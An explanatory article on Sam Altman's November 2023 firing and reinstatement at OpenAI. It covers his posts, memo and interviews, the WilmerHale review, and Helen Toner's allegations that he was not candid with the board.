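# Sam Altman's own account of his November 2023 firing from OpenAI

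## The firing and what Altman said at the time, November 2023

Sam Altman is a co-founder and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board of directors fired him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave no example. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and on 29 November he formally resumed the job under a mostly new board. Interviewers have asked Altman about the firing ever since. In May 2026 he also answered questions about it under oath, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins. Altman's statements from November 2023 are mostly short posts on X (formerly Twitter), plus one long memo to staff and a telephone interview.

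### The board and its announcement

OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, as a company's shareholders usually can. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and when it needed capital in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could pay investors a limited profit. The nonprofit kept control of that subsidiary, and Microsoft, the biggest investor, held only a minority economic interest, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, should benefit all of humanity. Under the bylaws, a majority of directors could add or remove board members, and in November 2023 the article *Non-profit motives* described the board as "answerable only to itself".

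This prior board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI and had helped found it: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Fortune (2023) noted that three more directors had left earlier in 2023, which left a board where four votes made a majority. Without Altman's vote or Brockman's, all four of the others had to agree, and they did. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, so he had no shares to resist them with. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) contrasted this with Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta.

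OpenAI (2023) published the board's announcement within about half an hour of the call in which Altman learned of his firing. The board said that his departure followed a "deliberative review process" and that it had concluded he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities and that they had lost confidence in him. They did not identify a false statement, a date or a subject on which Altman had misled them, or explain how they had carried out the review. They made no allegation about money or the safety of OpenAI's systems, though their wording did not exclude either. They also thanked him for his "many contributions".

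On Saturday morning Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a note that Altman's firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", as quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. However, Lightcap was not a director, and by Sunday he was among the executives pressing for Altman's return, so his note is weak evidence of the directors' reasons.

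### From the text message to the return

The main events are undisputed. The earliest detailed record is Brockman's post from that Friday night, which Axios printed in full in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president*. Altman reposted it, so it can be treated as his account too.

On Thursday 16 November Sutskever texted Altman to ask if they could talk at noon the next day. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence* reports that Altman joined the video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula One race, and found Sutskever with the three independent directors. Sutskever told him that he was fired and the news would go out very soon. At 12:23 p.m. Sutskever sent Brockman a link to a second call, where Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but could keep his job. He quit within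 hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had known since the night before that the board was making her interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before it was announced.

Sutskever at first defended the decision. "This was the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit," he said, as quoted by Read Max. By Altman's account, some of the directors had called him by Saturday the 18th to ask whether he would discuss coming back. The Verge (2023), citing a source close to Altman, reported that day that the directors had agreed in principle to resign but had then let a 5 p.m. deadline pass. Fortune (2023) reported that on Sunday the 19th Altman and Brockman were at OpenAI's headquarters, and that Altman was asking for governance changes, including the removal of existing directors. The directors refused.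 That evening they told staff that Altman was not returning, and they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Twitch. Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By the morning of Monday the 20th, more than 500 of roughly 700 employees had signed a staff letter, according to Fortune (2023), and about 95 percent had signed by the evening. In the text preserved by the internet-culture site Know Your Meme, the signatories complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. They said they might resign and join Altman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every director stepped down and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. Loyalty was one motive, and money may have been another, because OpenAI had been about to let employees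 sell part of their stakes to outside investors and Altman's departure endangered the sale.

Sutskever signed too. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that morning. He did not say that the candor charge was false. His change of side left him outnumbered on the board, where D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held the other three seats. The deal came late on Tuesday the 21st, after talks that had begun on Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023). Altman would return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, with D'Angelo and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers as the other members. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman formally returned on the 29th.

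### What Altman posted, and when

Altman posted on X almost every day of the crisis, usually in lower case. Chris Lehane, a communications strategist advising him, urged an aggressive social-media campaign, so it is reasonable to read the posts partly as negotiating tactics. It is unclear how much any single post influenced the directors.

Altman's first post was a farewell, published at 4:46 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, a little over an hour after the announcement. "i loved my time at openai," he wrote, adding that he had loved working with "such talented people" and "will have more to say about what's next later". He wrote about OpenAI in the past tense and did not contest the firing. There were no talks yet for the post to influence, though in the last line he let staff and investors know that he had plans.

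By the evening the tone had changed. In a post that Altman shared with his followers, Brockman wrote that the two men were "shocked and saddened by what the board did today" and were still trying to work out what had happened. Altman then wrote that the day had been "sorta like reading your own eulogy while you're still alive". He called the "outpouring of love" awesome and advised people to tell their friends how highly they thought of them. The post was warm and also drew attention to how many people were taking his side.

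Later that night Altman made a pointed joke, writing that if he started "going off", the board should come after him "for the full value of my shares". The Chinese-language timeline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman被解雇* records the wording. Altman owned no shares, so the post, read literally, meant that the directors had no financial hold over what he might say about them.

On Saturday night, after the missed deadline, Altman posted "i love the openai team so much". Prominent employees, including Murati, whom the directors had appointed to replace him a day earlier, replied with heart emojis. Their public replies showed the directors who supported him, two days before the staff letter.

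On Sunday, November 19, Altman posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's headquarters holding a green guest pass, captioned "first and last time i ever wear one of these". Goldman pointed out in *Sam Altman is back at OpenAI … with a guest badge* that he did not explain why he was there. The caption could mean either that he would next enter the building as chief executive or that he would not enter it again. That fits the all-or-nothing terms that Protos' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman fired and hired in one weekend* attributed to him and Brockman, which required every director to resign.

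Altman's posts about Microsoft are harder to interpret. When Nadella announced the new research team, Altman replied "the mission continues", at 3:24 a.m. Eastern time on Monday. The reply suggested that he had accepted the job and that he could pursue OpenAI's purpose at Microsoft. It also helped to make the staff's threat to resign believable, since Microsoft had, according to their letter, promised jobs to all of them. But later on Monday he wrote that "satya and my top priority remains to ensure openai continues to thrive", in a post reproduced in Republic World's *OpenAI's success is our top priority*. He probably would not have written this if he had simply changed employers. In another post that day he told staff that they would all work together "some way or other", and ended with "one team, one mission". Nadella was just as noncommittal on television, saying he was "open to both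 options" (The Verge, 2023). Together they kept open both the Microsoft job and a return to OpenAI, so the directors risked losing nearly the whole company if they held out.

Altman posted about his return on the night of Tuesday the 21st. Nadella (2023) reproduced the post with his own reaction in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*. Altman said that everything he had done over the past few days had been "in service of keeping this team and its mission together". When he decided on Sunday evening to join Microsoft, he wrote, "that was the best path for me and the team"; with a new board and Nadella's support, he now looked forward to returning to OpenAI. He presented the two decisions as one consistent effort. He did not mention the candor charge or that he had also been demanding the directors' removal.

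In private, Altman was "enraged", according to people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and complained that he should have managed the directors better and secured their allegiance. He also told friends that it was ridiculous for major shareholders to have no say in the company's governance. These reports are second-hand, but they show a grievance about control that he kept out of his posts. Fortune (2026) reported a text exchange with Murati, which came out at the 2026 trial, in which he asked whether things were going well or badly and she answered "Sam this is very bad".

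### The memo of 29 November

OpenAI published the messages that Altman and Taylor sent to staff on the day Altman formally returned. Altman's message runs to well over 800 words, and he spends most of it thanking Murati, Brockman, Shear, the management team, the researchers who had resigned and come back, the staff as a whole, Microsoft, and OpenAI's customers and partners.

In the memo, Altman writes of Sutskever, one of the people who fired him, "I love and respect Ilya" and "I harbor zero ill will towards him." Disclaiming ill will implies that there was something to resent, and this is the closest Altman comes in the memo to acknowledging that anyone did anything to him. Sutskever had publicly expressed regret nine days earlier, but Toner and McCauley had not, and Altman's thanks to them are narrower. He thanks them and D'Angelo for working towards "this solution that best serves the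 mission", and thanks the two women for putting "a huge amount of effort" into "this process". That solution removed both women from the board. It is impossible to tell from the memo whether he meant the thanks warmly, and he and Toner were quarrelling publicly within months.

He also writes that Microsoft had been ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal", so the Microsoft job he had called the best path was, by his own description, the fallback. He thanks Taylor, Summers, Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky and the former OpenAI director Will Hurd for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis. Taylor and Summers then formed the committee that oversaw the inquiry into the firing, and hired the law firm WilmerHale for it.

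Altman gives no reason for the firing in the memo. He does not repeat the candor charge, deny it, or admit to any mistake. He refers to an "unclear and unprecedented situation", "this crisis" and "recent events". A memo meant to steady several hundred anxious employees is perhaps a poor place for a confession, and the new board had already promised an independent review. But staff who had demanded evidence from the old directors did not learn from Altman what those directors had objected to.

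### "Real misunderstandings"

In a thread on X that afternoon, after the news of his return, Altman (2023) went slightly further, writing that there had been "real misunderstandings between me and members of the board", and that it was "incredibly important to learn from this experience". Honest people can misunderstand each other without anyone being at fault, so he was disputing the prior board's charge that he had not been open with the other directors, without mentioning it. He promised to learn but did not say what he had got wrong. He thanked Toner and McCauley again, more generously than in the memo, for their contributions "to the strength of OpenAI".

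In the same thread, Altman defended D'Angelo, whom some users of X and Reddit had accused of engineering the firing because Quora's chatbot service, Poe, competed with a product OpenAI had just launched. Altman replied that D'Angelo had always been clear about the potential conflict, had recused himself when appropriate and had even offered to leave the board. The reply contradicted the most popular conspiracy theory among Altman's own supporters and protected a director he now had to work with. He added that such conflicts should be handled with "full disclosure" and the decisions left to the board, which is close to the standard of openness that the prior board said he had failed to meet.

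The Verge's interview with Altman and Murati (2023) took place by telephone the same day. When first asked why he thought the board had fired him, Altman said he welcomed the independent review and did not "have much else to say now". When asked why the board had lost trust in him, he replied, "That will be a better question for them." He said he did not "feel ready" to discuss what the misunderstandings were and did not want to interfere with the review. Murati added, "We don't know. You'd have to ask Ilya that." Her answer needs some caution, because later accounts placed her among the executives whose concerns about Altman had reached the directors.

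PC Gamer's *Triumphant OpenAI CEO spends a whole interview dodging questions* described all this as plain evasion. In Altman's defense, investigators were about to question the people involved, and a chief executive who publicized his version first could have influenced what his employees told them. But he did comment on something the review might cover when he said that "our governance structure had a problem". That statement blames the board's design and leaves out his own conduct.

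He also said that on the Saturday call, some of the board asked whether he would "be up for talking about it", and that he felt "hurt and angry" for a few minutes before deciding that of course he wanted to return. When the interviewer asked whether the board had then asked him to come back, he said "Yeah". The directors' decision on Sunday to turn him down and hire Shear is consistent with an invitation to talk, but much harder to reconcile with a request to return.

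The last question was what Altman had learned. He said he had no "neat, pithy sound bite" to offer and hung up. Moments later he called back and said, "I learned that the company can truly function without me."

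## The outside review, the Fridman interview and the dispute with Helen Toner

In the first weeks after his return, Altman talked more about how the firing had felt than about why it had happened. In December 2023 he told the comedian Trevor Noah, on the podcast *What Now?*, that he was still "a little bit in shock". *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him* (Mollman, 2023) describes a note that Altman said he wrote to himself when he could not sleep early on Saturday, the morning after he was fired. In it he asked what he could learn that would help him when other people went through something similar "and blame me like I'm blaming the board right now". Noah had been urging him to remember the feeling when AI put other people out of work, and Altman called the empathy he had gained "a blessing in disguise".

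At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Bloomberg's Brad Stone reminded Altman that he had said the previous spring that the board could fire him. "The board did that," Altman replied (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'*). He said he had been "super caught off-guard", "but this is the structure", and added that a body with that much power over him needed "some accountability too". When Stone kept asking about the five days, Altman objected to spending the audience's time on "the soap opera" instead of AGI. WilmerHale had by then been working on the outside review for over a month.

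### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete, published a summary of a few paragraphs and put Altman back on the board. WilmerHale's lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives.

WilmerHale's lawyers found that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman had led to the firing, rather than concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. They criticized the directors for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. The directors had expected the firing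 to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase only weakly clears Altman. A board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not required to, and OpenAI did not say what kind of conduct would have required dismissal. OpenAI also published no finding on whether Altman had lied to directors, so the phrase does not show that the lawyers found no lies.

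WilmerHale also concluded that the prior board's announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the decision and the reasons for it. The main reason given was that Altman had not been candid with the board. The lawyers therefore accepted that the directors fired him because they believed this, and not for a hidden motive such as D'Angelo's interest in a competing chatbot. That does not establish whether the directors were right about him. The announcement had also referred to a "deliberative review process", while WilmerHale found that the board rushed the decision without a full inquiry. As OpenAI worded it, the finding of accuracy covers the decision and the reasons but not the process.

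*Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) pointed out the same evening that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust. The finding on safety is also less clear-cut than it looks. Altman later told Jessica Livingston on her podcast, The Social Radars, that "some legitimate AI safety issues" had been part of the dispute, although he disagreed with the directors about them. Livingston co-founded Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman once ran.

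Altman and Taylor spoke to reporters on the day of the announcement, 8 March 2024. "I'm pleased this whole thing is over," Altman said, according to O'Brien and Hadero of the Associated Press. He complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company and "pit us against each other". A New York Times article published shortly before looked to the blogger thezvi like an advance leak from at least one former director. Taylor told reporters that WilmerHale had found the prior board "acted in good faith", a kinder account than the published summary gave.

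Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement: "As we told the investigators, deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be ..." They did not name Altman, but the sentence fairly clearly implies that they had given the investigators evidence of such behavior by him. OpenAI's summary of the review did not mention any allegation of deception or manipulation, even to reject it.

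OpenAI did not release the report, and it is doubtful that a full written one exists. Techzine reported that six people involved in the inquiry thought it appeared designed to limit transparency. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker asked Altman who had heard the findings. He said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", in a passage thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the report could lead to another investigation. These sources are anonymous and may hold grudges. Even if their claims are set aside, the public has only OpenAI's own summary of the inquiry. The two directors who supervised it had both joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

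### Altman's account to Lex Fridman

Later in March, Altman gave the podcaster Lex Fridman his longest account of the firing up to then. They discussed it for more than twenty minutes, and Altman called it the most painful professional experience of his life (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*).

Fridman asked how "deep and rigorous" the directors' deliberations had been, and whether a few conversations had simply escalated until someone suggested firing him. Altman did not answer this. He said that the directors were "well-meaning people on the whole", that people under stress and time pressure make "suboptimal decisions", and that OpenAI would need a board and a team that could work under pressure. He had not been present when the other directors conferred, so he may have known little about their deliberations. But OpenAI had just published a finding on this point that favored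 him. Perhaps he did not want to restart a dispute he had said was over. It is unclear what time pressure he meant, since the directors picked the date of the firing themselves and he named no deadline.

Altman said more about the board's design. Most boards answer to shareholders, he said, but the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless someone writes other rules. He granted that this has advantages, but said OpenAI's board should ideally "answer to the world as a whole", as far as that was practical. In his notes on the interview, thezvi agreed that Altman had identified a real and unsolved problem with nonprofits, but replied that someone has to have final authority. The board's independence from investors was also deliberate. Altman did not say how the world could hold directors to account, and none of the governance changes announced that month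 provided a way to do so. They included a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

Altman also blamed the board's membership. After Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left in 2023, he said, "we couldn't agree on who to add". As one of the six remaining directors, he was partly responsible for that deadlock. He also thought too few of the six had board experience. He told Livingston that the firing would not have happened if even one of the three who left had stayed. He may be right, but the four votes against him would still have been a majority on a board of seven, so the extra director would have had to change somebody's mind.

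Altman told Fridman that the replacement directors were chosen "on the battlefield," with no time for a rigorous process. He said the old directors had suggested Summers, and he thought he had proposed Taylor even before that weekend. For later appointments, he said, OpenAI was choosing directors in groups so that the board as a whole would have nonprofit, business and legal expertise.

By Altman's account, he accepted the firing almost at once. After "a little period of confusion and rage" on Friday afternoon, he began planning a small AGI research effort, and it did not occur to him that anyone might reverse the decision. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they were going to fight it, but he went to bed still excited about the new project. When two directors called on Saturday morning and said they had not meant to destabilize things, his first instinct was to refuse to come back.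 He then kept hearing that a deal was almost done, until Shear was appointed on Sunday night, which he called "the low point of the whole thing." Otherwise, he said, he had felt more love than anger.

This is consistent with what he said at Davos and with his farewell post on the Friday. But there are reasons to doubt it. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman flew home to San Francisco that day and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". The phrase suggests he was already thinking of returning, although he may have chosen it afterwards, when he knew the outcome. thezvi raises a different objection. Altman told Fridman that at times he had feared the crisis would be one of the worst things ever to happen for AI safety. If he believed that and wanted above all to keep OpenAI stable, he could have asked the staff to support Murati or Shear while he and the directors worked things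 out. He did not, and Fridman did not ask him why.

When Fridman asked whether the experience had made him more hesitant to trust people, Altman said yes. He described himself as an "extremely trusting person" who had always accepted getting "a little bit screwed" as a consequence of living with his guard down. Now he was planning for bad scenarios, and he disliked it. He said one could discuss "the level of trust I should have had" in the directors "or how I should have done things differently", but he then praised his staff without saying what he should have done. WilmerHale had described a loss of trust between the two sides, but in this interview Altman spoke only of his own loss of trust.

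Altman said he loved Sutskever and hoped to work with him for the rest of his career. A popular online joke was that Sutskever had voted to fire Altman because he had seen something frightening in the lab. "Ilya has not seen AGI," Altman said. "None of us have seen AGI." He called Sutskever "a credit to humanity" for how seriously he took the technology's dangers, but would not speak for him about his silence or his plans. On the press call, Altman had also declined to say what Sutskever's position at the company was. Sutskever left OpenAI that May.

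Later in the interview, Altman and Fridman discussed whether anyone should trust Altman with the power that AGI might bring. According to thezvi's notes, Altman said that no one person should have total control of OpenAI or of AGI, and admitted that the failed firing had made this harder for him to argue. The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not make the removal last.

In all their talk about the firing, Fridman never put the candor charge to him. Nor did he mention Helen Toner.

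### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

Altman's quarrel with Toner began with a policy paper she co-wrote, which her employer, CSET, published in October 2023. The paper is about how governments can judge what others intend to do with AI and make their own intentions believable. One method is the costly signal, an action that requires enough sacrifice that a bluffer would be unlikely to take it. One of the paper's examples compares OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something equally capable. The paper argued that this showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

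The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had complained to Toner about the paper and had told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her. He thought the paper was dangerous for OpenAI while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work, and she had indeed written it as a researcher, for policymakers, using OpenAI only as an illustration. But outsiders were bound to notice a director praising a competitor at her own company's expense, and a chief executive could reasonably raise that with her directly.

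The far more serious allegation is that Altman then left one director with the misleading impression that another thought Toner should go. According to The Wall Street Journal, several directors concluded this after comparing notes on their separate conversations with him. The New York Times identified McCauley as the director whose view he had allegedly misrepresented, and she told the others that the claim was false.

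The size of the board helps explain why this alarmed them. Even with Brockman and Sutskever on his side, Altman was one vote short of the four he needed to remove Toner. He had to win over D'Angelo or McCauley, and either would find it easier to agree after hearing that the other already had. Toner's departure would have left five directors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, so the independent directors would have lost the ability to outvote the company's executives.

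Toner said little at first. In a December 2023 interview, she said that a lawyer for the company had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she regarded as an "intimidation" tactic, according to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023). She went much further in a May 2024 podcast interview, covered in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that after the paper came out, Altman started lying to other directors to push her off the board. This was one of several allegations she made in that interview, and it is blunter than the Journal's "misleading perception", which could also describe a careless or misheard remark. Toner did not take part in the conversations in question, so her charge depends on what other directors told her, and neither she nor McCauley had published any notes or messages from the time.

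### What Altman has admitted

Altman made his first admission on the March 2024 press call, two months before Toner's interview. He apologized for a dispute with a former board member, saying he could have handled it "with more grace and care". O'Brien and Hadero do not report that he named her or said he had tried to remove her. Someone who heard only the apology might have thought he had lost his temper.

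Altman was franker in a Bloomberg interview published in January 2025. He said he had had issues with "various board members" over "what I viewed as conflicts or otherwise problematic behavior", and that they were unhappy with how he had "tried to get them off the board". He added, "Lesson learned on that." In *OpenAI #10*, thezvi singled out the plural "members" because it meant that Toner had not been Altman's only target. Altman did not say who the others were or what conflicts he meant. He also justified the attempt by saying that the people he tried to remove had, in his view, behaved badly. The March 2024 apology, as reported, had not included that justification.

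The Livingston interview came out later in 2025, but it was recorded as OpenAI was starting a run of product launches in December 2024, so the two conversations probably took place within weeks of each other. Altman told Livingston, a friend of nearly twenty years, that he had tried to get "one of the other board members off" and had done it "in a way that I think I didn't handle well". He used the plural when he described the same events to the other interviewer, so his statements should not be read as steady progress towards fuller disclosure.

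All of these admissions concern his manner. Altman concedes that he wanted at least one director gone, that he worked toward it, and that he did it badly. He has not conceded that he told any director something untrue about another's opinion, and he told Bloomberg that he did not think he had been doing anything "sneaky". Lobbying to replace a colleague is ordinary boardroom politics, which the bylaws allowed, but deceiving the people whose votes he needed would be a clear instance of what the directors said they had fired him for. thezvi thinks Altman probably did lie to directors about each other to engineer a majority. That is an inference from the reporting, and Altman's own words neither confirm it nor rule it out.

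He has admitted more about the demand he made after the firing than about Toner. In March 2024 he told Fridman only that, when the two directors phoned on the Saturday, he had thought it over and come back with "the stuff I would need". He told Bloomberg that he had offered to return "only if the whole board quits". He told Livingston that he was not proud of this demand and that it had not been constructive. He now believed that if he had offered to negotiate over a board he could work with, they would have settled the matter that same morning. On this account, his ultimatum prolonged a crisis that nearly destroyed the company.

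Altman told Livingston that by the time he got back to San Francisco on the evening of the firing, he and his colleagues understood "a little bit more" about the reasons. The first reason he listed for her was his attempt to remove a director. But when The Verge asked him twelve days after the firing why the board had stopped trusting him, he said that this was a better question for the directors.

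## Altman's answers to the charge of dishonesty, 2024 and 2025

Toner was the first director to explain publicly, with examples, why the board had stopped trusting Altman. In The TED AI Show's podcast episode *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), released on 28 May, she said that for years he had been "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and in some cases "outright lying to the board".

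Toner gave four examples, saying that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that he had lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. She said he always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, but after years of this the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Because her case rests on a pattern, a good answer to one example would not refute it. But outsiders can hardly judge a pattern from four examples, and Toner said there were more that she could not share.

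Toner also said that in October 2023 two executives had told the directors that they could not trust Altman either, and had sent screenshots and other documents to support this. She did not name the executives or publish the documents. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical charge-by-charge review, takes them to be Murati and Sutskever, as several news reports had. Murati had already told staff that she gave individual directors feedback about Altman when they asked, that he had heard all of it before, and that she had not supported the firing.

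Toner's claim about Altman's earlier career had weaker support. She said that Y Combinator had fired him, as The Washington Post had reported from anonymous sources. Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator with Livingston, replied that this was untrue. He said Livingston had told Altman that if he was going to work full-time at OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator, and Altman had agreed. Graham is a friend of Altman's, but he also had first-hand knowledge of the events.

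### The replies from Taylor and Altman

The podcast's producers sent Altman a transcript before release and invited him to respond. Taylor, the chair of the new board, sent the response. He said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He repeated WilmerHale's finding that the firing had not been about safety, finances or statements to outsiders, and pointed out that over 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman back. OpenAI referred other reporters, including those at PYMNTS, to the same statement.

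Taylor did not dispute any of Toner's four examples. The finding he cited covers what OpenAI told investors, customers and business partners, but Toner's complaint was about what Altman told the board. Taylor and Summers then wrote in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". That is direct testimony about his candor, but only towards a new board, after the old one had fired him for not being candid.

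Altman himself replied on 30 May, by video link to a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva. His interviewer was Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, which had signed a content deal with OpenAI a day earlier, as SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* noted. Thompson repeated Toner's claim about Twitter and asked if it was accurate, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). "I respectfully, but very significantly, disagree with her recollection of events," Altman said. He added that Toner "genuinely cares about a good AGI outcome" and that he wished her well, but he did not want to get into "a line-by-line refutation". He spoke briefly about ChatGPT, said again that he disagreed with her, and, when Thompson asked whether he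 was going to leave it there, said he thought so.

So in May 2024 he rejected Toner's account as a whole while discussing only one of her examples.

### ChatGPT's launch

Altman told Thompson that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" and had not expected what followed. The model behind it, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months. OpenAI had also finished training its successor, GPT-4, and had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". From the context, that plan seems to have been mostly about GPT-4. Altman did not say that he or anyone else had told the directors that a chatbot was about to come out. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* concludes that he appears to accept the factual claim and dispute only its importance, which seems right.

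There is good evidence that OpenAI had modest expectations for ChatGPT. In launch-day posts reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release". The Atlantic reported that many employees did not notice the launch, and that the highest guess in a staff betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. No published rule or board instruction required Altman to announce such a release in advance. Taken alone, the example shows that the board knew little about the company's products, and it is weak evidence of dishonesty.

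However, Altman made his defense harder in January 2025. He told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the claim that he never told the board about ChatGPT, although he conceded that he had not presented it as something that would be "a huge deal". In the same interview he described launching it against his team's advice. Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, quotes the objections as Altman remembered them: "It's a bad decision. It's not ready." Josh Tyrangiel, his interviewer, said that Altman rarely overrules his staff like this. A launch can be low-key in public and contentious inside the company, so the two descriptions are consistent. But a board responsible for the safe development of AI would have had an obvious interest in knowing that the chief executive was releasing a product his staff thought was not ready.

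### The Startup Fund

Toner complained that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund, without telling the directors, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent board member with no financial interest in the company.

In February 2024, three months before she spoke, OpenAI said that it had wanted to get started quickly, that its structure made it easiest to put the fund "in Sam's name", and that it had "always intended for this to be temporary". It also said that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. In April 2024 it emerged that he no longer owned it. According to the sceptical review, OpenAI made the February statement during an investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, when a lie would have been risky.

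The same author looked for a public claim by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI, and found none. The nearest was in his 2023 Senate testimony, when a senator asked if he made a lot of money and he answered, "I have no equity in OpenAI," which was true. Toner may have been thinking of things he said in board meetings, but she did not quote any.

All of this concerns whether Altman profited, but Toner's charge was that he had not disclosed the arrangement. If the directors had known about the ownership, they could have decided for themselves whether it was a harmless formality. Altman discussed the fund with Bloomberg, and Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called his explanation "at best rather disingenuous" but did not quote it. Nothing in Altman's published remarks from these two years clearly establishes that he told the directors about the fund or explains why he would not have.

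### The safety reviews

In May 2024 Toner gave no details of the inaccurate safety information. She said only that this had happened on multiple occasions and had made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well OpenAI's few formal safety processes were working.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, gave details in a 2025 book about OpenAI that draws on insiders' accounts. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, summarized an excerpt in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee, which reviewed the safety of new releases, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey also reports that Microsoft ran a test of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the directors.

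The allegation about the three enhancements is more damaging than those about ChatGPT and the Startup Fund, where the directors say only that Altman kept quiet. Here they say he told them something untrue about a subject they were there to oversee, and the committee's records should show who was right. He could have made an honest mistake, for instance if a colleague had told him that all three had been approved. The India case is less clear, because Microsoft ran the test and it is uncertain when Altman found out about it.

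Altman does not appear to have answered either story publicly in 2024 or 2025. His general disagreement with Toner's recollection predates Hagey's account. Taylor's statement that the firing was not about product safety does not rebut that account, because a director can be satisfied that a product is safe and still object to being wrongly told that a committee had approved it.

### "Reflections" and the 2025 interviews

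Altman said much more about the firing in the first months of 2025, mostly on occasions that he or OpenAI had arranged or with people he knew well. OpenAI invited Tyrangiel to spend a few days with Altman for a Bloomberg Businessweek cover story, *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI Under Trump*. On a podcast that Bloomberg (2025) released on 6 January, Tyrangiel said OpenAI wanted to straighten some things out for the record. Altman published an essay on his blog around the same time and thanked Tyrangiel for "sort of prompting this".

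In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that the firing had felt "like a dream gone wrong". He called it "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wished he had done things differently and hoped that he was now "a better, more thoughtful leader". This is the first of his longer accounts in which he counts himself among those who failed, but he described an institutional failure and did not identify anything he had done himself. In a footnote he thanked two friends, the investor Ron Conway and Brian Chesky, for having "stopped me from making several mistakes" that weekend, but did not say what those mistakes were.

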